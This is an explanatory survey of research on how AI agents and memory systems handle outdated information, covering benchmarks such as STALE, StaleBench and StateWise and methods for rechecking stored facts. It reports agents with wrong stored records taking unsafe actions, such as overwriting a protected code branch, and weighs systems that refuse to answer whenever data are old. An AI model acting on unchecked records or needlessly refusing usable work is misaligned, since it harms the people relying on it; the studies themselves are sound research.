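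More searching doesn't necessarily make citations more accurate. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found that links from the leading commercial models nearly always worked and usually led to a page on the right subject, but the page supported the facts only 39 to 77 percent of the time. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Their method applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so some of these failures may be missing citations rather than wrong ones.

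Onweller and colleagues ran the models in their own research agent, and finished products can behave differently. *Sources of Truth* (2026) reports that the same health questions produced 14.0 citations per answer in companies' consumer products but 9.4 through the companies' programming interfaces.

Dead links are the easiest of these faults to fix. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, examined reports from 2025. They found no sign that 13.3 percent of the links from Gemini's research agent, and 3.5 percent of those from OpenAI's, had ever existed. When they gave three other models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links fell below 1 percent.

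### Whether dates survive into the report

None of these audits checked whether a report gives the as-of dates of its sources. The closest example is in *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI investment research. One report stated that the British competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but linked to the authority's page, which gives the date as 3 November. This is a different fault from omitting a source's date, which a reader may not notice even after opening the link.

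*What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) measured the age of cited pages. For time-sensitive questions, 61 percent of the cited pages with a known date were less than 30 days old, compared with 32 percent for all questions. This shows that the search engines cite newer pages more often when recency matters, but not whether they show readers how old a page is.

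Hirsch and colleagues' method would probably miss a lost date too. Their judge checks whether the input supports the output, and a note that reads "42 cents a box, prices of 15 August" supports "42 cents a box". The sentence would pass at every step, even though the buyer could no longer tell that the price was from August. Singha Roy and colleagues' approach suits this problem better because it checks whether the report leaves out limits given in the sources. An audit of dates could start with pages that give clear as-of dates, then count how many remain in the searchers' summaries, the researchers' notes and the final report.

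## Tests of whether agents notice that stored information is out of date

Even if every step of a research system preserves the as-of date, an agent still has to notice when the information is no longer true. This is hard when nobody states the change outright. Suppose the box agent saved a note in March that supplier B delivers late, and in October it reads an email in which B mentions a new carrier. The email doesn't refer to the note, but an agent that has read both should at least ask whether B still delivers late before rejecting the supplier.

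### A cyclist with a broken leg

In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) call this an implicit conflict and test whether models notice it. A language model wrote 400 scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. Each scenario puts two relevant conversations into a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens, or roughly 110,000 words. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions breaking a leg playing basketball. The researchers ask the model three kinds of question.

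- A direct question: does the user still commute by bike? The model should recognize that the old information no longer holds.
- A question with a false premise: since the user rides every day, can the model draw up a maintenance plan for the bike? The model should object to the premise.
- An ordinary request: can the model suggest a commute plan for this week? The request mentions neither the bike nor the leg, and the model should suggest something other than cycling.

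| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from February 2026, had the best score of any existing model. When asked directly, it usually answered correctly that the user had stopped cycling, but when a request assumed that the user still cycled, it answered as if this were true in most cases. A buyer who writes "Since supplier B always delivers late, who else is there?" makes the same kind of request, and most of these models would probably have answered without mentioning the new carrier.

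Half of the scenarios change the same fact twice, such as when a user who lives in Seattle later signs a lease in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another, as in the broken-leg example. Gemini correctly answered 92 percent of the direct questions in the first type of scenario and 69 percent in the second.

Adding a memory system, software that saves notes and retrieves them later, helped surprisingly little. Chao and colleagues tested five with GPT-4o-mini, and only LightMem beat the model on its own, scoring 17.8 percent. LightMem retrieved the newer conversation for 77.5 percent of the direct and false-premise questions, but even when it did, the model failed 99 percent of the false-premise questions. When new information contradicted an old note, LightMem often found the note, but it marked only 3.3 percent of those notes as needing an update. An auditor who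 saw in such an agent's log that it had received both the March note and the October email could easily and mistakenly conclude that it had taken the email into account.

CUPMEM, the researchers' own prototype, checks old notes as soon as new information comes in. It marks each related note as still valid, outdated or uncertain, and the model may rely only on the valid ones. This mostly solved the false-premise problem. But CUPMEM did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests, which are probably what an agent gets most often.

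Some of the scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who has got used to life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in their boot during relentless dry heat. The test counts this as evidence that they no longer live in Portland, but they could be on holiday. A model that sensibly asked where they were might still lose the point. Every scenario also contains a change, so a system that declared all old information outdated would do well on the direct questions. In real use, most notes are probably still correct, so that system would usually be wrong.

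### Later scores

Most results published since May are for memory systems, and the leading models of late 2026 do not seem to have STALE scores yet. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes a method that checks a draft answer against changes in the user's situation and then repairs it. The method raised the score from 68.6 to 73.6 percent but did not improve results on a harder set of questions. *TRACE* (2026) reports 39 percent on one measure for the broken-leg type of scenario, compared with 18 percent for the strongest alternative.

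*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) reports scores of 52.0 percent for its own system, StateGraph, and 51.7 percent for CUPMEM, compared with the 68.0 percent that CUPMEM's developers measured. Two widely used memory systems, Mem0 and Zep, scored 6.2 and 4.0 percent. The gap between the two CUPMEM figures suggests that the set-up strongly affects the scores, so it would be a mistake to rank systems by comparing scores from these different papers.

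The same paper also measures how often a system discards valid information, which STALE does not. When a language model alone decided which notes to revise, it discarded valid information at a rate of 29 percent and kept outdated information at a rate of 42 percent. The full StateGraph system cut these rates to 5.2 and 10.8 percent.

### Room A or Room B

In STALE, the model has to work out that something changed. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tests an easier case, where the current answer is in the context. An agent has to book a meeting room. An old note gives Room A, and a current calendar gives Room B, which is correct.

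They wrote 300 such scenarios and divided them into two suites. In the Safety suite, the model always sees the calendar, so it can book the right room without any note. In the Benefit suite there is no calendar, and a model without a note can only guess among three options. They gave each model the scenarios with no note, a correct note, an outdated note, or both notes together, and calculated two measures:

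reliance = share of cases in which the model acts on the outdated value

change in accuracy = accuracy with the note − accuracy without any note

If a model books Room B every time without a note but only 20 times in 100 with the outdated note, the change is −0.80. A negative number in the Safety suite means that the agent would have done better with no memory.

The models were four versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the Benefit suite they followed the outdated note in 92 to 100 percent of cases. Hu and Ramachandran call this over-trust, but the note was the only information the model had, and most people would also have gone to Room A. A careful assistant would add that it was relying on an old note, but the test scored only which room the model chose.

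The Safety suite is more informative. In it, the researchers made the outdated note look more and more plausible, for example by giving it a newer date. The table shows how often each model followed the note.

| Model | Plain old note | Trap level 1 | Trap level 2 | Trap level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19% | 48% | 43% | 63% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 43% | 45% | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 9% | 83% | 93% |
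| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 2% | 94% | 100% |

When the note was plainly old, the 8B model never followed it and was among the most reliable, with 100 percent accuracy. At the strongest level, it followed the note every time and its accuracy fell to zero, the worst result of the four.

To find out which features caused this, Hu and Ramachandran tested all 16 on/off combinations of four of them. A feature's effect is the average reliance in the eight combinations with it minus the average in the eight without it.

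| Change to the outdated note | Effect on Qwen3-0.6B | Effect on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A date newer than the calendar's | +0.26 | +0.56 |
| No label identifying it as a note | +0.23 | +0.32 |
| An official-looking source | +0.13 | +0.14 |
| A place before the calendar entry | +0.22 | −0.11 |

A false newer date led the 8B Qwen model to choose the wrong room in 56 more cases out of 100. An official-looking source had a quarter of that effect. Llama-3.1-8B, from a different developer, also followed newer-looking notes more often (+0.41), so the effect isn't limited to Qwen.

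Models relied on the note much more once it was a day newer than the calendar entry, and making it newer still added little. In a separate test, the larger models read the dates correctly. This may be why a false date misled them more, since a model must be able to tell which date is later to be misled by it.

A misdated document, such as a price list, could do as much damage as a misdated note. When the researchers presented the same wrong information in both forms, the 0.6B model followed the document 62 percent of the time and the note 31 percent of the time. The 8B model followed both about equally often.

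### What helped

Hu and Ramachandran compared three ways of handling a conflict between an outdated item and a current one. When both items were in the context with nothing to distinguish them, the 8B model was right 41 percent of the time. Adding a source and a date to each item raised this to 95 percent, and removing the outdated item raised it to 100. For the 0.6B model, the figures were 49, 79 and 95 percent. A written instruction to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect, and in some settings it made the models follow the outdated item more often.

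Resolving the conflict before the model saw it worked best for models of every size. But the researchers knew which item was outdated because they had written the scenarios. A company's software would have to identify the outdated item itself, which is harder than removing it.

All these models are far smaller than those behind commercial agents. The calendar was also fixed text in the prompt, so the agent couldn't open it again or ask anyone about the room. A larger model with a working calendar might well check. The experiment is better evidence of how dates affect a model's choice than of how often real agents book the wrong room.

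### A correct reading of a wrong date

Preferring a newer note is reasonable. If a colleague wrote "Room A" the day after someone last edited the calendar, the meeting may have moved. The 8B model read the dates correctly and drew a reasonable conclusion from them, but the conclusion was wrong because one of the dates was wrong.

Agents can easily produce wrong dates of this kind themselves. Suppose supplier A raises its price to 45 cents on 10 December. On 12 December the agent tidies its notes and saves "supplier A: 42 cents" again, and the software stamps the note with that day's date. The old price now looks two days newer than the new one. If the agent reports "42 cents, according to a note of 12 December", it describes its source accurately, but the buyer has less reason to phone the supplier than if the agent had given no date.

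*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) reports a similar effect with web pages. The researchers gave models two archived versions of the same Wikipedia page and varied the collection date (when someone fetched a version) separately from the version's own date. Collection dates shifted the models' answers, even though a recent collection date doesn't mean the version is recent, since anyone can fetch an old version today.

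A note should carry the as-of date of its original source, and the software should copy that date whenever the agent rewrites the note. The date the note was saved can go in the log. If the software has only the save date, it should label it as such, because a model will probably treat an unlabeled date as the date of the fact.

### When the context holds several versions of a fact

An agent that never deletes anything will eventually hold many versions of the same fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. The memory holds "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and, later, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". Both match the question "Which team does Sagan play for now?" about equally well. An ordinary search returned an outdated version first 53 percent of the time.

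Sorting the top two results by date doubled the share of searches that put the current version first. Murshed then had Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, answer the question using the top five results.

| How the memory works | Current version comes first | Correct answers, no dates shown | Correct answers, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 46.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Ordinary search, top two sorted by date | 92.5% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
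| Keeps every version, newest first | 98.9% | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| Keeps only the newest version | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

Without dates, the sorting made the answers worse. The last two rows give the clearest comparison because both methods put the same statement first for every question and differ only in what follows. Leaving the old versions in the list lowered Qwen's score by 65.6 points. GLM-4.6, a larger open model, lost 29.5 points in the same comparison. When Murshed reversed the order of the sorted results, Qwen did better than with the ordinary search, so it may have treated the last statement in the list as the latest.

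Showing the year next to each statement almost closed the gap for both models. Dates helped much more here than in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, perhaps because the models in StaleBench could compare two dated versions of the same statement. Adding dates is also easy, and it lets the agent give the current answer while keeping the whole history, which the buyer may need later.

Sorting by date depends on the dates being right. When Murshed shuffled the dates among the statements, sorting put the current version first only 48.4 percent of the time, hardly better than not sorting. Overwriting old versions avoids this problem because it ignores dates, but it relies on information arriving in the right order. When the arrival order was shuffled, one overwriting method fell from 97.2 to 47.2 percent. If a colleague forwards an email with supplier A's August price after the agent has received the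 December list, the August price replaces the December one, leaving the agent with a single wrong price and no conflict to notice.

Murshed also tested several memory systems that developers already use, on a smaller set of 150 facts. Neither version of Mem0 that he tested returns a date showing when a memory was valid, so an agent that uses it can't report one unless the text of the memory includes it. Graphiti does mark outdated facts, so the information about staleness exists, as it did in the case of the school in Minab, but Graphiti's default search doesn't use it. The current version of a fact came first in 34.7 percent of default searches, and in 83.3 percent once Murshed made the search use the marks.

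### An old fact next to its correction

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, isolated the effect of a single outdated statement. They gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones. One statement named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, which is false but counted as correct in the test. The other three were unrelated. Both models answered all 74 questions of this kind correctly.

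The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with an older one that named the real author, Pierre Beaumarchais. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 100 to 44.6 percent, and Qwen3-14B's fell to 87.8 percent. All 50 new errors were the outdated answer, although the correction was still in the context and the instructions explained which statement counted.

Retrieving more text also lowered accuracy. With a history of 455 statements, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45 to 32 percent as the researchers raised the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens, even though the retrieved text always included the newest statement. An agent that reads sixty pages about cardboard boxes may be more likely to use an old price than one that reads four, although its list of sources would look more thorough.

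The outdated answers in this test were often true in the real world, so the models had probably learned them in training. That alone wasn't enough to mislead them, because they easily gave the fictional answers when the old statement was missing. But the old statement may have misled them more because it matched what they had learned. If so, the effect would be weaker for an unfamiliar fact, such as a supplier's private price. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the old statement from that of the models' memory.

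### Whether models know where their knowledge ends

A model's training cutoff, after which its training data contain little or nothing, is the closest thing to an as-of date for an answer from parametric memory. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the point at which their answers suddenly got worse. They compared that point with the cutoff the developer published and the one the model itself gave.

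| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024 to January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024, with an earlier partial drop in February 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | September 2023, with an earlier partial drop in February 2023 |

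Most of the models that were wrong about their cutoff placed it too early. That is the safer mistake, since the user will think the information is older than it is. But if an agent dates all its knowledge to 2021, the user can't tell which facts are from 2021 and which are from 2023. Developers' stated dates are generally closer to the true cutoff, so software should add the developer's date to an answer from memory instead of asking the model. Even these dates are approximate, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may know about events from a few months after its stated cutoff.

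A model's knowledge may also end at different dates for different kinds of information. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 monthly figures about the US economy, such as inflation and share prices. Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge of these figures ended in mid-2021, more than two years before the drop that Pęzik and colleagues measured with news questions. Yet the model claimed knowledge of figures up to early 2023, seven quarters past that point.

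GPT-5 was better at identifying its cutoff, since it stopped claiming knowledge in the quarter when its knowledge ended. It was much worse at judging which individual facts it knew. It picked the right figure for 76 percent of the harder questions but claimed to know only 38 percent of the figures. It was right 95 percent of the time when it said it knew the figure, and still right 61 percent of the time when it said it didn't, compared with about 27 percent for guessing.

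The questions were multiple-choice, which may make GPT-5 look less honest than it is. Someone who can't state a share price may still recognize it among four options, and "I don't know" is then a fair description. Still, the result means that an agent's denial of knowledge is weak evidence that its answer didn't draw on parametric memory.

Qian and colleagues also told the models to answer as if it were an earlier date. The share of GPT-5's answers that claimed the outcome was already known fell from 39 to 1 percent, but its accuracy barely changed, going from 76 to 75 percent. The instruction changed how the model described its information but not which information it used. Similarly, an agent that begins a sentence with "As of June 2023" may be using information from any date.

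### Whether anyone has tested calibration about staleness

The buyer most needs to know how likely it is that the price is still 42 cents. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well calibrated agents are when they estimate this likelihood for stored facts, though related work covers parts of the problem.

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to testing whether agents notice outdated information. It uses 3,511 questions about facts that can change, such as who holds a post, and compares the answer at a model's cutoff with the answer in April 2026. This tests whether researchers can detect that a stored fact has changed, but the result is a yes or no, and an old price list usually calls for a judgment somewhere in between.

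*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on personal memories with conflicts that can't be resolved from the text. The models were better at recognizing and explaining the conflict than at expressing calibrated uncertainty or asking the question that would settle it. An agent like this might mention both the March note and the October email, then reject supplier B as firmly as if it had read only the note.

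Existing tests of calibration in search agents don't check how old the evidence is. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as well calibrated if it answers only when its evidence is clear and sufficient. The August price list is clear and sufficient to answer the question, so an agent that relied on it in December would count as well calibrated. Requiring the evidence to be current as well would take data on when each source stopped being true.

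Estimating a source's age is an older research problem. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of questions that involve time, describes methods for estimating when a document was written from its wording. For web pages, the tool Carbon Date searches archives, social media posts and search engine records for the earliest trace of a page. These methods estimate when a document was written or a page appeared, not the as-of date of its information. No test seems to measure how well agents find the as-of date.

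An agent could instead look up whether a newer document has replaced its source. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tested four models on this and found that they did nearly as well as a simple lookup when the publisher's record of replacements was correct. When the researchers deleted entries from the record, the models missed many replaced documents that they had caught from the texts alone, usually without mentioning any doubt. This happened even when the record truthfully stated only that it listed no replacement. When the record was labeled as incomplete, most of the models performed roughly as they had without it, including raising false alarms. An agent that finds no newer price list in the company's files should therefore report where it looked, since readers can easily mistake "no newer list found" for "still current".

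A proper calibration test would need both facts that changed and facts that stayed the same, but STALE and StaleBench include only facts that changed. The changes would also need to have happened after the model was trained, because Qian and colleagues' results suggest that telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work. Supplier prices would suit such a test well, because a company could check a random sample of them by phone.

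## Conclusions that go out of date after they are reported

Phoning supplier A on 6 December would show what its boxes cost that day, but the company doesn't order until 20 December. The price could change in between, and adding "prices of 15 August" to the recommendation wouldn't prevent that. This limit of labels is the strongest reason for an agent to recheck old data or refuse to use them. A label makes a bad order less likely only if the buyer acts on it, and the commanders in the Minab case bypassed their warnings to save time.

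### The chance that a price still holds

Suppose box prices change at a constant rate with a half-life of 90 days, meaning that half of them have changed after 90 days. The chance that a price still holds after *t* days is then

chance = 2^(−*t*/90)

On 6 December the August price is 113 days old, and the chance that it still holds is about 42 percent. By 20 December, the day of the order, it is 127 days old and the chance is 38 percent. If the supplier confirms the price by phone on 6 December, it only has to hold for 14 more days, and the chance that it does is about 90 percent.

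The 90 days are only an illustration. A company could estimate the true figure from its own old price lists.

| Half-life | August price still holds on 20 December | Price confirmed on 6 December still holds on 20 December |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5% | 72% |
| 90 days | 38% | 90% |
| 365 days | 79% | 97% |

A changed price doesn't always make the recommendation wrong, since a small rise would still leave supplier A cheaper than B. But the comparison also depends on B's price and the exchange rate. If both prices and the exchange rate had to stay the same, and each changed independently with a half-life of 90 days, the chance of all three lasting 14 days would be 72 percent.

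Assuming a constant rate of change works poorly when changes follow a calendar. If supplier A sets new prices every 1 January, a price recorded in August is almost certainly still right on 20 December but almost certainly wrong on 2 January. Facts may also change together, as when a jump in the price of paper leads every supplier to raise its prices in the same week. In such cases, an expiry date or relevant news is a better guide than the age of the data to whether a conclusion still holds.

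### News that arrives between the advice and the order

*Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* divides the age of evidence into the time before the decision and the time between the decision and the action. If facts change at a constant rate, the chance that a fact still holds at the time of the action is the product of its chances of staying true through each period. For the boxes, that is 42 percent times 90 percent, or 38 percent. Perfect evidence on 6 December would raise the 42 percent to 100, but the result would still be only 90 percent. To do better, the agent has to learn of changes that happen after it gives its advice.

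In the paper's example, an assistant chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 the electricity company announces emergency work at a substation, which will cut power to the restaurant's district from 19:50. The choice was right at lunchtime, but the outage makes it wrong. The announcement doesn't mention the restaurant or its district.

The paper proposes a ledger of decisions to catch such cases. When the assistant chooses the restaurant, it records the choice, the alternative, the evidence, the time of the dinner and the deadline for changing plans. It also records background facts, including which substation supplies the district. A model then writes three to eight watch conditions describing events that would spoil the plan. Search software compares each news item with the open decisions and sends it to the three that match best. At the deadline, the model reads what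 has arrived and keeps or changes its choice.

For the boxes, the watch conditions might be "supplier A issues a new price list" and "the dollar falls below 81 euro cents", the rate below which B would be cheaper.

The researchers tested the ledger on 128 invented decisions about dinners, train journeys, hikes and shop pickups. Later news should have changed half of them.

| News sent to each decision | Decisive notices delivered | Claude Sonnet 4.6 correct | Qwen3-235B correct | Ministral 8B correct |
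|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Items naming the chosen option | 25% | 62.5% | 57.0% | 52.3% |
| Items matching the decision's text | 62% | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| Items matching the text or any background fact | 100% | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| Items matching the text or the watch conditions | 92% | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| Everything published | 100% | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

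Once a decisive notice arrived, all three models changed their choice at least 90 percent of the time. The two weaker models gained little overall because they also abandoned plans that should have stood. Even when they received only news about the chosen option, they dropped every plan affected by a disruption that would end before the activity began, while Claude kept all of those plans. Watch conditions helped the weaker models most, probably because they let through fewer misleading items. Of 96 notices about things that the background facts mentioned only in passing, watch conditions delivered 20, while matching on all the background facts delivered 89.

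All the data were synthetic. The 50 percent in the top row follows from the design, because half of the choices had to change and a model that receives no news keeps every choice. It does not show that real facts change at a constant rate. The notices were also true and gave clear times, whereas a real supplier may raise its prices without announcing it.

The ledger also covers only news published after the decision. If supplier A raised its price on 1 October, news that arrives after 6 December may not mention it. For a price that anyone can look up, checking again on 20 December is simpler than keeping a ledger and catches changes from both before and after the decision. A ledger is more useful for events that nobody would think to check, such as work at a substation.

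### Withdrawing a conclusion when its source changes

EA-Graph, a memory system for coding agents by Hsu and colleagues, grades the evidence for a fact as proven, partial or unknown. An answer that depends on several facts gets the lowest grade among them. The system grades freshness separately, and it refuses to answer if even one of the facts is stale. Hsu and colleagues chose refusal over a caveat because they expect an agent to use the answer despite the caveat.

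The EA-Graph paper's coding example is a program that calculates prices from a table in a file called rates.py, with a "base" rate of 0.10 and a "vip" rate of 0.80. An agent checks that the program handles both rates as its reference version does, and EA-Graph stores a short code computed from each value. Later, a new reference version arrives with the same base rate but no vip rate. EA-Graph computes the codes again and keeps the claim about the base rate. It marks the claim about the vip rate "unprovable" because the agent cannot settle it, however much work it does. The program still uses 0.80, the last verified value, but the agent may no longer claim that this is right.

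A system that tracked only whole files would have withdrawn both claims. In the researchers' test projects, that method flagged about 88 of 96 program behaviors when changes had affected only about 17, so roughly four in five of its flags would have been needless.

Hsu and colleagues asked two Claude models which earlier claims they could no longer support, and scored the answers from 0 to 1. Across seven generated projects, the smaller Haiku 4.5 had a median score of 1.00 with EA-Graph and 0.27 with ordinary written notes. Sonnet 5 scored 1.00 with EA-Graph, 0.97 with notes, and 1.00 with no record, because it could usually work out the changes from the files. The benefit of EA-Graph may therefore shrink as models improve, at least in projects small enough to reread. The test did not cover partial evidence or answers that depend on several facts.

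EA-Graph detects changes to a source, so it can miss changes in the facts the source describes. If supplier A announces new prices by letter but leaves the August list on its website, the list's code stays the same and EA-Graph would still treat the list as fresh.

An outdated fact can also undermine conclusions that an agent stored separately. If the box agent's March note about supplier B's late deliveries is out of date, a later note that B is unsuitable may be too. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks which memories depend on others. In its hotel example, a memory about Hotel X supports a claim, and a decision uses that claim. When the hotel sells out, the system marks the memory as superseded, the claim as needing verification and the decision as useful only as history. Memories that don't depend on the outdated one stay active, even if they are similar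 to it.

On 300 questions, PACMI answered 99 percent correctly, compared with 90 percent for the best alternative. Most of this advantage came from a separate check for outdated assumptions in the question. Without tracing, errors rose only from 3 to 11, which could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Tracing might matter more in a large store, because each test case had only six old memories and the model could see most of them anyway. But the researchers supplied the links between memories by hand, and an agent would have to record or infer them itself. PACMI also made 400 extra model calls, four times as many as the next-highest method.

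### Rechecking compared with removing

Withdrawing an outdated fact leaves the agent without the information it needed. *StateWise* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss with 150 coding tasks in which one of the agent's stored records was either made wrong or removed.

| The agent's stored record | Correct outcomes | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
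| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong, and the agent asks for approval before acting | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrong, and StateWise rechecks and repairs it | 93.3% | 0.0% |

Removing the record prevented most of the unsafe actions but left most tasks undone. Asking for approval prevented all the unsafe actions but left even more tasks undone.

To find out which records matter, StateWise changes or removes one record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the plan changes, StateWise checks that record against the current project or, if the record is about what the developer wants, asks the developer. It then saves the correction for later tasks. In one example, the agent plans to overwrite a shared code branch because the branch was recorded as unprotected. StateWise finds that the branch is now protected, so the agent submits its changes for review instead.

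The agent did better with a wrong record and StateWise than with a correct record and no StateWise, so part of the gain must come from something other than fixing that record. The developers' replies were simulated, and each task had only one faulty record. Still, the gap between 45 and 93 percent is strong evidence that rechecking records works better than just removing them when the current facts are available.

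A general reminder to recheck was much less effective. An agent that was told to refresh its information but chose for itself what to check scored 42.0 percent, while StateWise scored 88.7 percent in the same comparison.

Agents also choose badly what to check when they can make only a few checks. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave models six inherited notes and let them check the sources of only two. One purchasing scenario closely resembles the case of supplier B. A note warns against a cheap vendor because of unreliable deliveries, but two later quarters of delivery data show that the warning no longer holds. When the models chose which notes to check, they made the decision that fitted the current data in 36 of 150 runs. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks on the outdated warning, the models made that decision in 146.

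That result depended on knowing which note was outdated. In a related test, simply telling the models to prefer checking notes that state a limit on something they might do worked nearly as well. A buyer's agent could follow this rule by first checking any note that excludes a supplier. Showing the date of the newest source record beside each note had no clear effect on what the models checked.

Models also misjudge when to recheck. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) asked people whether, after some time had passed, an agent should answer from an earlier result or call its tool again. Even with time stamps, no model scored above 65 percent for agreement with people's choices, where guessing would score 50. The models sometimes relied on old results and sometimes repeated searches for facts that hardly change. People preferred a direct answer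 in 1,904 of the 3,016 cases with a clear preference, so an agent that always rechecked would go against their preference in most of those cases.

Few memory systems seem to have a separate step for checking whether a record is still valid. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that this check is "barely a stage at all" in the work it covers.

### What a recheck or a refusal costs

Whether a phone call to check the price is worthwhile depends on the size of the order. There is a 62 percent chance that supplier A's price has changed by 20 December. If a third of such changes would make another supplier cheaper, the recommendation is wrong about 21 percent of the time. If a wrong choice costs 2 cents a box, the expected loss is about €41 on an order of 10,000 boxes and €2 on an order of 500. A ten-minute call that costs €7 in staff time is therefore worth making for the large order but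 not for the small one. A program that can look up the price for a fraction of a cent should do so every time.

Refusing to use an old price is worse for the buyer than rechecking it, because the buyer also loses the recommendation. If prices have a half-life of 90 days, an agent that refused every 127-day-old price would refuse 38 correct prices in every 100. For prices confirmed two weeks earlier, about 90 in every 100 refusals would be needless. Buyers would soon look for a way around such an agent. A refusal based on age also relies on the date being right, and false dates easily mislead models.

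Delay matters little for the boxes because the agent has two weeks to reach the supplier, but in the restaurant case there are 20 minutes between the announcement and the last chance to change plans. Still, the power seldom fails, so an assistant that refused to recommend anything until someone had confirmed the power supply would be useless for most dinners.

*Can LLM Agents Learn to Test?* (2026) describes a graded approach to notes for agents that test phone apps. The agent uses confirmed notes normally and treats tentative ones with caution. If the app's version has changed, a note becomes suspect, and the agent may use it only after checking it against the current screen. A note that fails the check is stale and stays out of the agent's instructions. The agent skips the check if it would change something in the app or require a login. Similarly, an agent could check a supplier's price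 by phone without the side effects of placing a trial order.

A model that clears out old facts can also delete unrelated ones. Murshed tested a method in which a model reviews related entries whenever new information arrives, and keeps, rewrites or deletes each one. When the method used GLM-4.6, the current fact came first in 95 percent of searches. The smaller Qwen2.5-14B also deleted facts that the new information didn't concern, and for 13 percent of the facts, no version remained in the search results.

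The best evidence for a caveat that gives the date comes from Murshed's other tests, in which models could almost always pick the current fact from a list of old and new ones when they were shown the years. But the list included the current fact, whereas a buyer who has only the August prices can't learn the December price from the date.

### When old data are the best available

Sometimes nobody can recheck in time. If Supplier A's office is closed on 20 December, a company that needs boxes that week has to choose on the evidence it has. A recommendation marked "prices of 15 August, not confirmed" is then more useful than a refusal, because the buyer can act on it and knows to allow for a higher bill.

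The rules for storing copies of web pages make the same allowance. RFC Editor's *HTTP Caching* lets software that can't reach the original site serve an outdated copy in some circumstances. An early version of the standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *13.1.5 Exceptions to the Rules and Warnings*, also required the software to mark such a copy with a warning.

Agents also need old data to answer questions about the past. An auditor who asks why the company chose supplier A needs the August price, even if that price was out of date by December. In the PACMI tests, a method that overwrote old memories answered 42 percent of historical questions correctly, while PACMI, which kept old memories and marked their status, answered all the historical questions correctly. An agent can keep an old record and still refuse to base a new order on it.

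An outdated fact can support a safe choice if the reader knows it may be outdated. For example, an agent may have only the old Arizona rule, which gave voters five business days to fix a ballot signature. A voter learns nothing if the agent refuses to answer, but if it gives the rule and says that it is from an earlier election and the time may now be shorter, the voter can go to the election office the next morning, which is early enough under either rule.
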